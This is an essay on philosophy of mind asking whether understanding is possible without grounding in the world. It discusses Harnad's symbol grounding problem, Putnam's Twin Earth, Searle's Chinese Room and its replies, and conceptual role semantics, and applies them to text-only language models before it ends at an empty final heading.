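# Can there be genuine understanding without grounding in the world?

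## The question and the concepts it needs

The symbol grounding problem is the problem of how symbols can mean something to the system that uses them, and not only to the people who read its output. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who named the problem, illustrated it with a dictionary in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990).

Suppose you have to learn Chinese using only a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Whenever you look up a string of characters, you find only more characters. Learning a second language this way would be very hard but possible. People who decipher dead scripts and secret codes manage something like it, because they already speak a language, can count how often each sign appears, and have some idea what an ancient culture or an enemy government is likely to write about. Harnad thought it would be impossible to learn a first language this way, and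 he added in a note that even the whole of Chinese literature would not help. In his example, the entry for "zebra" consists of the characters for "horse" and "stripes". A learner with only the book could find out that the zebra sign goes with those other signs, and could look up each of them in turn, but could never connect any of them to an actual animal.

Harnad aimed this at a theory of mind then in favour, which held that thinking is just manipulating symbols by rules. A symbol system in his sense has tokens of arbitrary shape, rules that operate only on the shapes, and enough regularity for an outsider to interpret the whole system as being about something. The shapes and rules are the syntax, and the meanings of the symbols are the semantics. In the dictionary case, the semantics seems to come entirely from the reader. His other illustration was John Searle's Chinese Room, in which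 a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following rules. Harnad saw grounding as a problem for people who want to model a mind, not for artificial intelligence in general, because an automated dictionary can do its job without its entries meaning anything to it.

The example appeals to intuition and isn't a proof. The first-language learner clearly never finds out which animal the zebra sign stands for, but may still learn something. Someone who had mastered the book could spot a misprinted definition, say which words have opposites, and work out that the stripes sign applies to whatever the zebra sign covers. Whether that counts as a limited kind of understanding or none at all depends largely on what people mean by "genuine" understanding.

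### What "genuine for the system" could mean

Some people who ask the question want to know whether the system's states have original meaning, that is, whether they are about something in their own right. Ink on a page has only derived meaning, which comes from its interpreters. Harnad uses "intrinsic" and "parasitic" for much the same contrast. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, give the example of words that ants happen to trace in the sand, which mean something only to a passer-by who can read. Harnad holds that the words in a book get their meaning from what is in people's heads, but Coelho Mollo and Millière think a sentence that a person utters is meaningful without any help from its hearers, because it comes from a mind whose states already have meaning. The two views have similar consequences for a machine, because on both the main issue is its internal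 states. If those are about something in their own right, it is much easier to say that its sentences are too.

A different demand is for internal understanding, which a system has when it commands the relations among its own concepts and uses that command itself. The evidence for it is inference, paraphrase and the correction of mistakes. The printed dictionary contains the link between zebras and stripes but does not use it. A reader who has memorised the entry uses the link when she hears that there is a zebra in the yard and concludes that there is something striped in the yard. This description of understanding leaves out what the concepts refer to.

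People may also use "understanding" to mean the subject's own impression that it understands. This impression can be wrong. A student can follow a proof with complete confidence and then be unable to reproduce it. The impression presumably also requires consciousness, which Harnad (2003) distinguishes from grounding in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, an encyclopedia entry with the same title as his earlier paper. He imagines a robot that lives among people for a lifetime and correctly identifies and handles everything it talks about. He thinks this robot would be grounded but might still not be conscious.

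These readings are easy to confuse, and confusing them usually does harm, because a system could satisfy one and fail the rest. For example, Coelho Mollo and Millière treat "edge detectors", neurons in the visual cortex that fire when there is an edge in front of the eyes, as good candidates for states with original meaning. Yet nobody would credit such a neuron with a command of concepts, let alone an impression of understanding edges. Coelho Mollo and Millière also claim that some states of some language models have meaning independently of human interpreters, but they decline to say whether the models understand anything. In their view, grounded states may be a step towards understanding but are unlikely to be enough for it.

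### Reference, and two kinds of competence with words

Reference is the relation between a word or thought and the thing in the world that it is about. Since Gottlob Frege, at the end of the nineteenth century, philosophers have distinguished what an expression refers to from what it means. In 2003, Harnad gave the example of "Tony Blair", "the UK's current prime minister" and "Cherie Blair's husband", which then had the same referent but three different meanings. He suggests treating a word's meaning, in one sense, as the means by which someone picks out its referent. This still leaves open how words connect to the world. To find Cherie Blair's husband, you need to be able to find Cherie Blair and know what a husband is, and at some point the means of picking things out must be something other than more words.

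In *Lexical Competence* (1997), the philosopher Diego Marconi turned from reference itself to speakers' abilities with words, which are easier to observe. He distinguished referential from inferential competence, and a post on the Brains blog, *lexical competence*, illustrates the difference with an apple. Referential competence is the ability to say "apple" when shown an apple, and to pick out the apple when somebody says the word. Inferential competence is the ability to draw good conclusions that depend on the word, such as that if this is an apple, it is a fruit. Marconi holds that neither reduces to the other.

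Psychologists study the referential side by asking people to name a picture, and the inferential side by asking for the word that fits a definition, such as "bee" for "Animal from which we obtain honey". *Referential and inferential production across the lifespan* (2023) describes an experiment in which Fargier and Laganaro recorded electrical activity in the brain during both tasks. They tested the idea that speakers get to the word differently, through a visual concept or through associations with other things they know, but then turn it into sound in much the same way.

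*Inferential and referential lexical semantic competence*, a review of evidence from people with brain damage, reports support for a double dissociation, in which some patients lose the referential ability and keep the inferential one, while others show the reverse. This is good evidence that the two abilities rest on partly separate machinery in an adult brain, but much weaker evidence about the dictionary learner. The patients who can no longer name what they see spent years seeing and naming things before their injury, and whatever those years contributed to their knowledge of word relations may well have survived. The dissociation therefore shows that inferential competence can outlast referential competence, but leaves open whether anyone could acquire the inferential kind without ever having had the referential kind.

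A person can clearly understand a single word without grounding, at least if they have a good command of many other words. *Understanding Natural Language Understanding Systems. A Critical Analysis* (2023) gives the example of someone who knows something of what "aardvark" means but couldn't point to one. This person still seems to be talking about aardvarks, and says something false if he says that they lay eggs. If so, a person can refer to a kind of thing without being able to recognise it, and a lack of referential competence does not by itself show a lack of reference.

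### Twin Earth, and narrow and wide content

The best-known argument that reference depends on more than what is in the speaker's head is Hilary Putnam's, from his essay "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975). Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, which is like Earth in almost every detail. The lakes and rain there consist of a liquid that looks, tastes and behaves like water in ordinary conditions, and the inhabitants call it "water", but its chemical make-up is not H₂O. It is some other compound, which Putnam abbreviated to XYZ. Go back to 1750, before anyone on either planet could tell the two liquids apart by analysis, and consider an Earthman and his double. They have the same sensations and the same dispositions to speak, and each would say that water is wet, falls from the sky and fills the lakes. Yet when the Earthman says "water" he refers to H₂O, and when his double says it he refers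 to XYZ. If the Earthman were to travel to Twin Earth, point at a lake and say "that's water", he would be mistaken, although he would have no way of noticing it. Putnam concluded that what is inside a speaker does not settle what the speaker's words refer to. (Human bodies are largely water, so the two men can't strictly be exact duplicates. Most philosophers regard this as a blemish in the example and not in the argument, since one can run it again with a substance that bodies don't contain.)

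Philosophers describe the result using two notions of content, which is what a thought represents. Wide content depends on the thinker's surroundings or history as well as on what is inside the thinker. The two men's thoughts differ in wide content, since one is about H₂O and the other about XYZ. Narrow content would depend only on what is inside the thinker, so it would have to be the same for both men. Philosophers disagree about whether narrow content exists. A standard difficulty is that it is hard to say what the shared content is. In the sentence "they both think that water is wet", "water" refers to H₂O, so the sentence correctly describes only one of the men. Defenders reply that the two men reason and act in exactly the same way, that this sameness needs explaining, and that a shared narrow content would explain it.

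The two men also have the same internal understanding, as far as the story goes, because each would draw the same inferences with "water" as the other. Twin Earth is therefore a direct argument that internal understanding doesn't fix reference on its own, at least for words like "water" that name natural kinds. It doesn't show that internal understanding is worthless without contact with the world, or that it could exist without such contact, because both men have drunk and washed in what they call "water" all their lives. Putnam varied which world his speakers were in contact with, whereas the dictionary learner has no contact with any world apart from the book.

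Original meaning need not be narrow, although both terms suggest something that a system has by itself. Original meaning cannot depend on interpreters, but it can depend on the environment to any degree. The Earthman's thought is about H₂O partly because of where he lives, yet it is still his own thought, and it is about H₂O whether or not anyone interprets him. Coelho Mollo and Millière make this point when they say that the contrast between intrinsic and extrinsic meaning is independent of the dispute over whether content depends on the environment.

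### Five things that go by the name of grounding

Writers on this subject use "grounding" for several different connections, and some apparent disagreements are only about what the word means. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five of these connections.

| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and the thing it is about | The word "Paris", or a map of Paris, and the city |
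| Sensorimotor | A word or concept and the system's representations of perceiving and acting | "Football" and representations of kicking, the look of a pitch, the sound of the ball |
| Relational | A word and other words | "Bachelor" and "unmarried", "male" |
| Communicative | One speaker's interpretation and another's | A listener asks for a garbled remark again, so that both take it the same way |
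| Epistemic | Words and a store of recorded facts | MYCIN, an early program for diagnosing blood infections, searches its medical rules for a match with the patient's symptoms |

They argue by elimination that only referential grounding bears on whether symbols have original meaning. Relational grounding ties words to other words, as a dictionary does. A store of facts consists of more representations, and how those came to be about anything also has to be explained. The same is true of what two speakers agree on between them. More surprisingly, they apply this argument to sensorimotor grounding too. An image of a football inside a system is one more representation, and linking a word to it doesn't explain what makes it an image *of* footballs. They allow an exception for words like "and", which don't stand for any object. The role of such a word in inference may be all the meaning it has,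 so relational grounding may be enough.

The elimination is persuasive, but it depends on a sharp distinction between things and representations of things. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, is less sure of this distinction, pointing out that people also generally deal with the world through some representation of it. He uses "weak referential semantics" for cases where a system's words correspond to another representation of the world, and "strong referential semantics" for cases where they connect with the world itself. A critic will say that the weak kind is not really reference. But if so, someone needs to explain how human perception achieves the strong kind, and that explanation would have to go beyond saying that we can see the things.

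In this report's question, as in ordinary use, "grounding" without an adjective means a connection to the world through perception and action. This is wider than sensorimotor grounding as the table defines it, which stays inside the system, and narrower than referential grounding, which covers whatever makes a word refer. So a system that lacks grounding in this ordinary sense might still use words that refer. Coelho Mollo and Millière believe that sensors and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference.

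### Models that learn from text alone

For most of the history of this debate, the dictionary learner was imaginary. The nearest real example is a language model trained only on text. A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose output depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers start with random parameters and a body of text that often runs to trillions of tokens. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. The network converts each token into a list of numbers, called a vector, and uses the preceding vectors to compute a probability for every token that might come next. Training adjusts the parameters to make the token that does come next more probable in that context. In symbols, the aim is to find parameters Θ that maximize the sum Σ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ), where uᵢ is the i-th token and k is the number of earlier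 tokens in view. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages that usually follow this "pretraining", in which developers train the model further on examples of the task they want it for, such as following instructions, then adjust it towards answers that people prefer, and in mathematics and programming reward it for answers that a computer can check.

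Harnad's argument doesn't automatically apply to a text-only model. He defined symbol systems as systems that manipulate arbitrary tokens by explicit rules, and he said that neural networks avoid the symbol grounding problem as long as they aren't meant to be symbol systems. But the networks he had in mind learned from sensory input. A text-only model uses vectors instead of symbols, and these vectors are not arbitrary, because words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors. However, only text shapes the vectors during pretraining. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore restate the problem for vectors and call it the vector grounding problem.

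Marconi's distinction between inferential and referential competence helps clarify the dispute about language models. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), Millière and Buckner cite the models' excellent definitions, paraphrases and summaries as evidence of inferential competence, but say it is more controversial whether the models have any referential competence. Søgaard goes further and finds it odd to deny that they have inferential competence. He suspects that many who call the models "all syntax" would, if pressed, accept that they have it and merely refuse to call it semantics.

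Many current systems handle more than text. Van Duijn and colleagues use "language model" for systems that may also process images and issue commands to tools, and they describe agents that act, observe what happens and adjust. The text-only model is thus a limiting case, useful for the same reason as Harnad's first-language learner, because it removes everything except the words. But a text-only model's limits may not apply to a system with a camera, and success by a system with a camera doesn't show whether words alone could have been enough.

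## Searle's Chinese Room and what it shows

The Chinese Room, which Harnad used as his second illustration, began as a criticism of particular computer programs. In the 1970s Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote software that answered questions about short stories. In one story a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. When asked whether he ate the hamburger, people infer that he didn't. Schank's software could give the same answer because it contained a "script", a stock of general information about what happens in restaurants. Enthusiasts claimed that a computer running the software literally understood the story, and that the program explained how people understand stories. The philosopher John Searle argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) that Schank's work supported neither claim.

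### The man in the room

Searle imagined that his own mind worked the way the theory says all minds work. In this scenario, he is alone in a locked room. He knows no Chinese, and isn't even confident that he could tell Chinese writing from Japanese or meaningless squiggles. People outside hand him a batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with rules in English for matching it to the first. They then hand him a third batch, with more English rules for choosing which Chinese shapes to hand back in response to it. The rules identify the characters only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a "script", the second a "story" and the third "questions". They call what he hands back "answers", and the English rules "the program".

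The same people also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers as any English speaker would. Suppose the programmers write such good rules, and he becomes so quick at following them, that nobody reading his Chinese answers could tell them from a native speaker's. To a reader outside, they are as good as his English answers, but Searle finds it obvious that in the Chinese case he understands nothing. A computer running the program has nothing that he lacks, so he concludes that it understands nothing either.

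Retellings often leave out the English half of the thought experiment, but it makes the case much stronger. It compares one person with himself, in the same room and with equally good output, so the difference between the two cases can't be the quality of the answers. It also helps Searle answer the objection that "understand" is vague. He agrees that understanding comes in degrees, and says that he understands French less well than English and German less well than French. But he needs only one clear case of understanding and one clear case of its absence, and he thinks that he, like the computer, understands no Chinese at all.

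Searle was more careful about the second claim, that the program explains human understanding. He said the example suggests, but does not demonstrate, that the program has nothing to do with his understanding of English.

Unlike Harnad's first-language learner, the man in the room already has a language, and he has seen and eaten hamburgers. But he has no link between the Chinese character for hamburger and what he knows about hamburgers. Given enough text and time, he might decipher some of the Chinese, as Harnad thought a codebreaker could, but he would have to work it out himself, because running the program would not do it for him. He also doesn't understand the relations among Chinese concepts, because to him they are relations among shapes. So the Room is not an example of someone who has internal understanding and lacks only contact with things, since the man has had that contact but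 has no internal understanding of Chinese.

### The premises

The story on its own supports a fairly narrow argument, which *The Chinese Room Argument* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out as a reductio. If "strong AI" is true, there is a program that makes anything that runs it understand Chinese. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese, so strong AI is false. Searle also drew a more general argument from the story, and in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (1990) he gave its steps as follows.

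1. Computer programs are formal, that is, syntactic.
2. Human minds have mental contents, that is, semantics.
3. Syntax by itself is neither constitutive of semantics nor sufficient for it.
4. Therefore programs are neither constitutive of minds nor sufficient for them.

The first premise means that a program's rules respond only to the shapes of symbols. The machine's material makes no difference, and Searle imagines a computer made of old beer cans and windmills. The second premise means that thoughts are about things, which philosophers call intentionality. In the third, "constitutive" means that having the syntax would be the same thing as having the semantics, and "sufficient" means that the syntax would guarantee the semantics.

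Searle concluded only that nothing could think *just because* it runs a certain program. He did not argue that machines can't think, since he regarded brains as machines, and he left open whether something made of silicon or vacuum tubes might think.

Some critics dispute the step from the first premise to the conclusion. David Chalmers parodied the argument in 1996: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, cakes are crumbly, and so following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake. A recipe alone makes nothing, but following it sets off physical processes that produce a cake. Similarly, a program does nothing until it runs on a computer, a physical system whose states cause one another. The parody shows that the premises must be about *running* programs for the argument to apply to computers, which makes the third premise much less obvious.

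Searle supported the third premise with the Room itself. He also said that the premise is at one level true by definition, because to distinguish syntax from semantics is to distinguish forms that have no meaning of their own from states that do. In 1990 he added an example in which the man gets bored and decides to treat the Chinese symbols as moves in a game of chess, while someone at the window reads them as predictions about the stock market. The shuffling is the same under each interpretation, so nothing in it could make the symbols Chinese words rather than chess moves.

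The chess example matters because, unlike the rest of the story, it doesn't depend on what the man knows or feels. But Searle doesn't show that a long conversation in Chinese could be read from start to finish as a sensible game of chess. It's easy to say that one sign stands for a bishop, but it might be impossible to keep up that reading for a thousand pages. This leaves open whether relations among symbols can rule out rival readings, a question Emily Bender and Alexander Koller later raised about language models with their "octopus test".

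### The system, the subsystem and the virtual mind

Strong AI is the claim that running the program produces understanding, and the man is only one of the things that might have that understanding. Searle called the most common objection to his argument the systems reply. Its defenders agree that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but say he is only part of a larger system that does. That system also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols.

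Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and symbols, do the calculations in his head, and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him. He still wouldn't understand Chinese, so, Searle argued, neither would the system.

This step is weaker than it looks, because a part of someone can do what the whole person can't. Jack Copeland's example is that modules in our brains solve tensor equations when we catch a cricket ball, though hardly any of us could solve one if asked. If so, the man's failure to understand Chinese doesn't show that nothing inside him understands it.

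Searle considered a version of this idea in which the man contains two subsystems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. He replied that they aren't remotely alike. The English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". But this describes what the *man* knows while he follows the rules, so someone who believes in a separate Chinese subsystem will say that Searle's reply begs the question.

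Searle accused his critics, with some justice, of begging the question too. He said the only reason to believe that a subsystem understands Chinese is that the right answers come out, but the dispute is about whether right answers are enough. He also thought the reply would attribute understanding to far too many things, including his stomach, which processes information at some level of description.

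According to the virtual-mind reply, running the Chinese program might create a new subject, distinct from both the man and the whole system. The reply therefore avoids claiming that a man plus some paper understands anything. Similarly, a games console can run two characters, one clever and one stupid, without having either character's traits. Marvin Minsky suggested this reply as soon as Searle's article appeared, as did Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher.

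David Cole later developed the idea by imagining what the room might be asked. Schank's programs answered a few questions about restaurants, but Searle wants his conclusion to cover programs that could talk about anything. So Cole imagines people outside asking, in Chinese, "How tall are you?", "What did you have for breakfast?" and "What is your attitude toward Mao?" The answers won't describe Searle's own height, breakfast or politics. A program could also answer in both Chinese and Korean, with different memories in each language, and the Chinese speaker could deny knowing any Korean. Cole concludes that *if* running the program creates any understanding, the man in the room isn't the one who understands.

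This is a good reason to think that the man's report doesn't cover every subject he may be running, but no reason to think that a second subject exists. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose finds it very implausible that a disembodied understanding could accompany someone's calculations without affecting his own consciousness. He may be right, but implausibility is not enough for Searle's argument, which was meant to show that there could be *no* understanding in virtue of the program. Searle therefore needs to rule out a second subject, and the philosopher Tim Maudlin complained in 1989 that he hadn't adequately done so.

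### The robot reply, and why the Room is not an argument for grounding

Other critics accept that a computer confined to a room understands nothing, but offer what is called the robot reply. They propose putting the computer in a robot with a television camera, arms and legs, so that it could see hamburgers, pick them up and learn what people call them. Someone who thinks understanding requires grounding would naturally make this proposal.

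Searle first pointed out that the proposal to put the computer in a robot gives up strong AI, because it adds causal relations with the outside world to the manipulation of symbols. He then argued that it fails anyway, by imagining the man from the Chinese room inside the robot in place of its computer. Unknown to the man, some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the robot's camera, and some of those he hands out make the motors move its limbs. He doesn't see what is in front of the camera or intend to move an arm. He only has more symbols to match. Searle concluded that the robot has no intentional states and moves only as a result of its wiring and its program.

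Jerry Fodor, who helped develop the computational theory of mind, agreed with Searle in 1980 that running the brain's program would not be enough for having beliefs, but thought Searle was wrong about the robot. Fodor argued that a man in the robot's head passing symbols along may well be the wrong kind of causal connection between the camera and the symbols, but that this doesn't show every kind is wrong. He admitted that nobody knew what the right kind would be. Fodor's point seems correct. Searle's robot shows that someone can handle signals from a camera without knowing what they are signals of, but it leaves open whether the robot's symbols refer to what the camera picks up.

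Tim Crane objected to another detail in 1991. Searle allows the man who has memorised the rules to walk about outdoors, but Crane argued that if the man began to act among Chinese people, he would probably soon work out what some of the symbols mean. This is plausible, and it supports the believers in grounding, because the man would learn the meanings by moving about in the world. He would learn them the way people learn a second language, by connecting new words with things he already understands.

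Searle thinks the Room lacks whatever biological power brains have to produce intentional states, and that grounding doesn't supply it. In his view, camera input adds nothing to understanding. He compares simulating a mind on a computer with simulating digestion, which won't digest a pizza. He also imagines the man turning the taps on a network of water pipes that copies, connection by connection, the brain of a Chinese speaker. He says there is still no understanding, because the pipes copy only the form of the brain's activity.

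So the Room is not by itself an argument for grounding, although people often use it as one. Someone who cites Searle against a text-only model but adds that a camera would help is rejecting his view that even a robot with sensors would not understand. That position is consistent, and Harnad held something close to it in 1990, but it needs a separate argument that the camera would help. Harnad later moved closer to Searle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, by 2012 he took the Room to show that even a robot with grounded symbols would lack feeling, including the feeling of understanding.

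### Whose point of view counts

Searle concludes that there is no understanding in the room because he, the man in it, finds none. He makes this explicit when he compares the Chinese system to his stomach. A defender of AI might say that the system takes in information, whereas the stomach takes in food. Searle answers that, "from my point of view", the Chinese symbols are no more informative than a meal is.

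Larry Hauser objected that Searle moves too quickly from "it seems to me that I understand nothing" to "I understand nothing". People who understand a language normally know that they do, but in principle someone could understand it without having that impression. This objection isn't very convincing when applied to the man in the room, because he lacks much more than the impression of understanding. If someone tells him in Chinese that the building is on fire, he can produce an excellent reply but won't know to leave. He also can't say in English what any of the stories was about. By any ordinary test, he is right that he doesn't understand Chinese.

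Searle and his opponents disagree about whether the man's report that he doesn't understand Chinese settles the matter. Suppose the people outside write, in Chinese, "Do you understand Chinese?" Searle stipulates that the room answers as a native speaker would, so its reply presumably means "Of course". Searle dismisses this reply because it came from following rules about shapes, while his opponents dismiss the man's report because he only carries out the steps, like one component in a computer. Each side can cite a first-person statement, but neither has an independent way to show that its statement is the one that counts.

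Cole imagined that each of his neurons was conscious and knew what it was doing, such as squirting chemicals at its neighbours. The neurons might find it absurd that together they produced someone who understood English, and they would be wrong. The example shows that the view from inside a component can mislead. It doesn't show that the man in the room is a component in the same sense, because we know independently that Cole's brain produces someone who understands English, and nobody knows this about the room.

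In the water-pipe version, the man just works the taps, and Searle's verdict no longer depends only on the man's report. It persuades us because we have the intuition that plumbing doesn't understand things. Searle thought he had a more principled reason, the difference between form and causal power, but the example does little to convince a reader who doesn't share the intuition.

The choice of point of view also affects which kind of understanding is being tested. If "genuine" understanding requires conscious experience, a first-person report is at least the right kind of evidence, though the man can still report only on himself. Searle increasingly took this view, and by 2010 he was describing the Room as a demonstration about consciousness. If the question is about internal understanding, we learn little from the man's impressions. Daniel Dennett raised this complaint about the third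 premise. He suspected that Searle had confused the claim that syntax can't produce semantics with the claim that syntax can't produce *consciousness of* semantics.

### The luminous room

In *Could a Machine Think?*, the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland (1990) agreed with Searle that the room doesn't understand Chinese, but they rejected his argument's third premise. They thought that this premise, on which his conclusion mostly depends, assumes what he needs to prove. Classical AI was a research programme built on the hypothesis that the right structure of symbol manipulation, suitably connected to inputs and outputs, would produce the same mental states that people have, and Searle can't refute that hypothesis just by asserting that it is false.

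To show what was wrong with Searle's argument, Paul and Patricia Churchland built a parallel one about light. Its premises are that electricity and magnetism are forces, that the essential property of light is luminance, and that forces by themselves neither constitute luminance nor suffice for it. The conclusion is that electricity and magnetism neither constitute light nor suffice for it. The Churchlands imagined a critic offering this argument in the 1860s, just after James Clerk Maxwell had suggested that light consists of electromagnetic waves. To support the third premise, the critic describes a man in a dark room who waves a magnet up and down. According to Maxwell, this sends out electromagnetic waves, but the room stays pitch dark.

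But Maxwell's theory is true. The man is waving the magnet about 10¹⁵ times too slowly, so the waves are far too long and weak for human eyes to see. The Churchlands think the Room is flawed evidence in the same way, because it relies on what we can notice in a strange case when we don't know what meaning consists of. In their view, only further research could settle whether symbol manipulation can produce meaning.

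Searle replied that the two cases aren't alike. Electromagnetism is a physical phenomenon with causal powers that research can uncover. Formal symbols have no causal powers except to bring about the next step when the program runs, and we already know everything that matters about zeros and ones. If the Churchlands mean the physics of the machine, they have abandoned strong AI, because its supporters say that the hardware doesn't matter.

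This reply leaves out a possibility. Every machine that runs a given program shares a pattern of causes and effects, whether it is made of silicon or beer cans. The pattern is physical in each machine, but doesn't belong to any particular material, and it is what defenders of strong AI usually have in mind. Searle gives reasons to doubt that such a pattern could be enough for meaning, but the matter isn't closed by definition. The luminous room does what the Churchlands wanted, which was to reduce the third premise from a logical truth to a disputed hypothesis. It gives no positive reason to think that the hypothesis is false. (William Rapaport, who does think so, has long argued that syntax of the right kind is all there is to understanding.)

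The Churchlands expected little from classical AI. They put their hopes in neural networks, which in their view transform vectors rather than manipulate symbols by rules, so the Chinese Room argument doesn't apply to them. Searle answered with a "Chinese gym", in which many men who speak only English play the parts of the nodes and connections in a network. The Churchlands objected that no single neuron understands English either, and that a fair copy of a brain would need about 10¹⁴ people, the population of more than 10,000 Earths. Searle's better argument was that anything a parallel network computes can also be computed one step at a time by a serial machine or a man with a rule book.

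### What recent authors make of it for language models

That point also applies to current language models. A model produces its output by doing arithmetic on lists of numbers, and a person with a pencil, the model's parameters and a very long time could do the same arithmetic by hand without learning any Chinese. If Searle's argument worked against Schank's programs, using neural networks doesn't by itself avoid it.

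Some authors nevertheless think that the new systems have undone the argument. Nonzero's commentary *Yes, AIs 'understand' things* claims that the way language models achieve their fluency "fatally undermines" it, while allowing that Searle's conclusion might still be true. Kim makes a more limited claim in *Understanding Is Not a Scalar*, holding that the Room persuades people through a picture of a man leafing through a fixed rule book, where only the rules connect the signs for "mountain" and "river". This was a fair picture of AI in 1980. But nobody writes a language model's rules by hand, and its vectors for related words are not arbitrary. Kim also cites evidence that some models' reports about their own internal states are causally connected to those states, whereas the man in the room cannot tell whether he is answering about geography or feelings.

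Kim does not conclude that language models understand, and says that the formal argument may survive. That seems right, since the man doing sums by hand would learn nothing about mountains and rivers, however neatly the numbers were arranged. But we can no longer assume that the system contains only arbitrary pairings of shapes, an assumption that made it easy to dismiss every candidate for understanding except the man. Kim proposes asking separately how far a system's representations capture the structure of the world, whether it has access to its own states, and whether it has experiences. On this scheme the Room is an odd case, because it has plenty of experience, all of it the man's, but almost no representation of the world's structure or access to its own states.

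Fluent language models have also weakened an older objection to the Room. In 2001 Robert Damper dismissed it because a program that could hold such a conversation was science fiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry now describes putting Searle's questions to ChatGPT. ChatGPT explained the difference between a hamburger and the word "hamburger", and said that it understood English. When the questioner asked about Searle, it agreed that his argument applied to it and denied that it truly understood. Both statements are weak evidence of whether it understands, because it was trained on human writing, in which people claim to understand English and philosophers deny that computers can. Searle's argument relies on the report of a human inside the machine, whose word we are used to trusting, and we have no comparable witness for a language model.

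Another response to Searle is to deny that understanding requires subjective experience or the causal powers of a brain. *A Loosely Wittgensteinian Conception of the Linguistic Understanding of Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) defends the view that understanding a language is a skill. A system has it if it can carry out a wide range of linguistic tasks about as well as people do, and can adapt by itself to new ones. On this account, the systems of that time did not yet qualify but came surprisingly close. Searle would call this behaviourism, but the criterion is stricter than giving good answers to a fixed set of questions, and Schank's restaurant program would fail it badly.

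The philosopher Emma Borg separates the meaning of words from the mind of whoever produces them. According to Kim's summary of Borg's 2025 paper, a language model's output can have genuine semantic content because it belongs to an already meaningful practice of communication, to which the model in effect defers. Borg distinguishes such content from original intentionality. If she is right, the slips of paper from Searle's room are presumably meaningful Chinese too, even though the man who writes them can't read them.

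## Meaning as a concept's role among other concepts

Searle and the Churchlands disputed whether syntax can be enough for semantics, but neither side explained how relations among symbols might amount to meaning. Supporters of conceptual role semantics try to explain this by holding that a word or concept has its meaning because of what a thinker does with it, above all the inferences she draws to and from sentences that contain it. Whiting (2006), in *Conceptual role semantics*, reports that many philosophers see this view as the main rival to theories based on truth or reference.

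### From the use of words to the role of concepts

The idea grew out of Ludwig Wittgenstein's suggestion that the meaning of a word is its use. The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars made it more definite. He thought that when we tell someone that the German "und" means *and*, we are telling them that "und" does the job in German that "and" does in English, rather than connecting the word with an object. For Sellars, a word's job could include moves from seeing something red to saying "this is red", from one sentence to another by inference, and from "I shall now raise my hand" to raising it.

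Gilbert Harman applied the idea to thought. His *(Nonsolipsistic) Conceptual Role Semantics* (1987) holds that words get their meanings from the concepts and thoughts they express, and that concepts get their contents from their function in a person's psychology. By "nonsolipsistic" he means that this function includes dealings with things outside the person. For example, a concept is the concept of red partly because it is involved in perceiving red objects.

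For Sellars and Harman, a concept's role includes more than its relations to other concepts. Someone who believes that understanding requires grounding could accept Harman's whole theory and add that a text-only model lacks part of the role of "red". Conceptual role semantics supports the possibility of understanding without grounding only if the relations among concepts are enough by themselves for meaning, or at least for something worth calling meaning.

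Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, defends a version in which a concept's role lies entirely inside the body. The role is what the concept causally contributes to reasoning and decisions, between sensory input and movement. Only some of a concept's causes and effects count as part of this role. Block compares it to the culinary role of herring, which includes their effects on human dining but not the amusement they may give to penguins.

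Block illustrates this with a thinker who has an internal sentence, "Felix is a cat → Felix is an animal". The arrow means "if … then" because of what it leads the thinker to do. If she also has "Felix is a cat", she tends to add "Felix is an animal". If she has "Felix is not an animal", she tends to add "Felix is not a cat". If she wonders whether Felix is an animal, she tends to check whether he is a cat. Block wants to describe these tendencies purely in terms of what causes what, because an account of meaning that relied on meanings would be circular.

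### Two examples

"And" is the easiest case for the theory. Logic textbooks give two rules for it:

- Introduction: from A and B taken separately, infer "A and B".
- Elimination: from "A and B", infer A, and likewise infer B.

Christopher Peacocke calls inferences with this special status "primitively compelling", as Block (1997) notes in *Semantics, Conceptual Role*. Provided that the rules never lead from truth to falsehood, they also settle in every case whether a sentence with "and" is true, without anyone having to point at anything. If A and B are both true, "A and B" must be true, because the introduction rule leads to it. If either is false, "A and B" can't be true, because the elimination rule would then lead from a truth to a falsehood.

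A word like "uncle" has a longer list of links. If Omar is Lena's uncle, then he is male, he is the brother of one of her parents or the husband of a parent's sibling, and she is his niece. In the other direction, if Lena's mother has a brother, then Lena has an uncle. Someone could learn all this without meeting an uncle. Meeting a few wouldn't help much, since uncles don't share a distinctive appearance.

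But the rules for "and" mention no other particular concept, while the links for "uncle" lead to "male", "parent" and "husband", which have links of their own. A learner who knows only these links understands "uncle" no better than she understands the related concepts. Harnad's dictionary has the same problem. A role theorist will reply that the related concepts get their meanings in the same way and at the same time. Block describes learning "energy", "momentum", "acceleration" and "mass" in his first physics course. Nobody defined these terms in words he already knew. He learned how they relate to one another, how some of them relate to familiar words, and how to calculate the right answers to problems.

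The physics course is good evidence that people can learn a group of concepts together, without definitions from outside the group. But Block already had a language to connect them with and a lifetime of experience pushing and lifting things. He was much more like Harnad's second-language learner than Harnad's first-language learner.

### Piantadosi and Hill's argument about language models

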